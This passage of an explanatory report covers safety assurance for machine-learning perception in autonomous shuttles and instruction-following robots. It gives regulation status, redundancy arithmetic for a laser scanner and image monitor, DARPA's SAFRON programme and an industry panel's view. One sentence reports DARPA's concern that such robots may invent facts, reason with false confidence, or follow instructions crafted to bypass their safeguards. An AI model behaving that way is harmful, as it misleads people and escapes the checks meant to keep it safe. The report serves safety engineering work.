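| EASA's AI trustworthiness proposals | Sent out for consultation in November 2025 | Not while they remain proposals |
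| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Draft approved by a working party in January 2026, with a final vote due that June | Only once in force, and in countries that apply it |

The UN draft makes a safety case part of a vehicle's approval, which could make much of the work described here a legal duty rather than just good practice. Both the EASA and UN texts were still changing in 2026, so a developer should check their current status before relying on either. A shuttle team also has to follow the law of the country where it operates, which may require a permit for driverless vehicles regardless of the international documents.

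### Combining safeguards or finding new methods

Hodge and colleagues report that two research groups, one led by Hsu and the other by Ranjbar, think learned detectors need the support of methods whose behaviour engineers can analyse. Both groups expect safe autonomous systems to need neural networks as well as traditional methods based on explicit models of the vehicle, because the traditional methods are hard to extend to new situations and neural networks lack well-understood guarantees.

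For the shuttle, the other safeguard could be a laser scanner with a simple rule to brake for any solid object at least 20 cm high in the planned path. If the scanner catches 90% of the dangerous objects, the image monitor has to catch only half of the remaining 10% to meet the 95% requirement. AMLAS allows redundancy from components that don't use machine learning to reduce what must be shown about the learned component. But the scanner and monitor may miss the same objects, as with a shared encoder. If the monitor catches only a fifth of the objects the scanner misses, the two together miss 8% of the dangerous objects, which is more than the 5% allowed.

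The laser rule can't detect that a stop sign is part of an advertisement, and it may make the shuttle brake for a harmless cardboard box. The rule works for the shuttle because the task is narrow and engineers can define a dangerous object by its size and position.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, is seeking new assurance methods through its SAFRON programme for robots that use foundation models to follow spoken or written instructions in open environments, including for tasks they were not specifically trained to do. DARPA considers current methods inadequate because these robots may invent facts, reason with false confidence, or follow instructions designed to bypass their safeguards. Applications closed in January 2025 and the programme is still running, but DARPA's description of it includes no results.

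These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different machines. A shuttle has a route, a speed limit and a short list of fallbacks, so engineers can write a requirement and test it. A robot told to "clear out the storeroom" might come across a gas cylinder, a sleeping cat or a box of confidential files, and a height limit can't separate what it may move from what it may not. A conventional safeguard around its arm could prevent collisions but wouldn't stop the robot from throwing away the wrong box.

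At the USC workshop in October 2025 where Ford Otosan presented its work, a panel from Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman discussed whether foundation models were ready for safety-critical autonomy. USC Viterbi reports that the panelists agreed language models like ChatGPT were not yet adequate for autonomous vehicles and drones. This was the judgement of three experts, and models have improved since. The panelists were also judging models that run the vehicle, which is a much larger responsibility than sorting recordings or raising an extra alarm.
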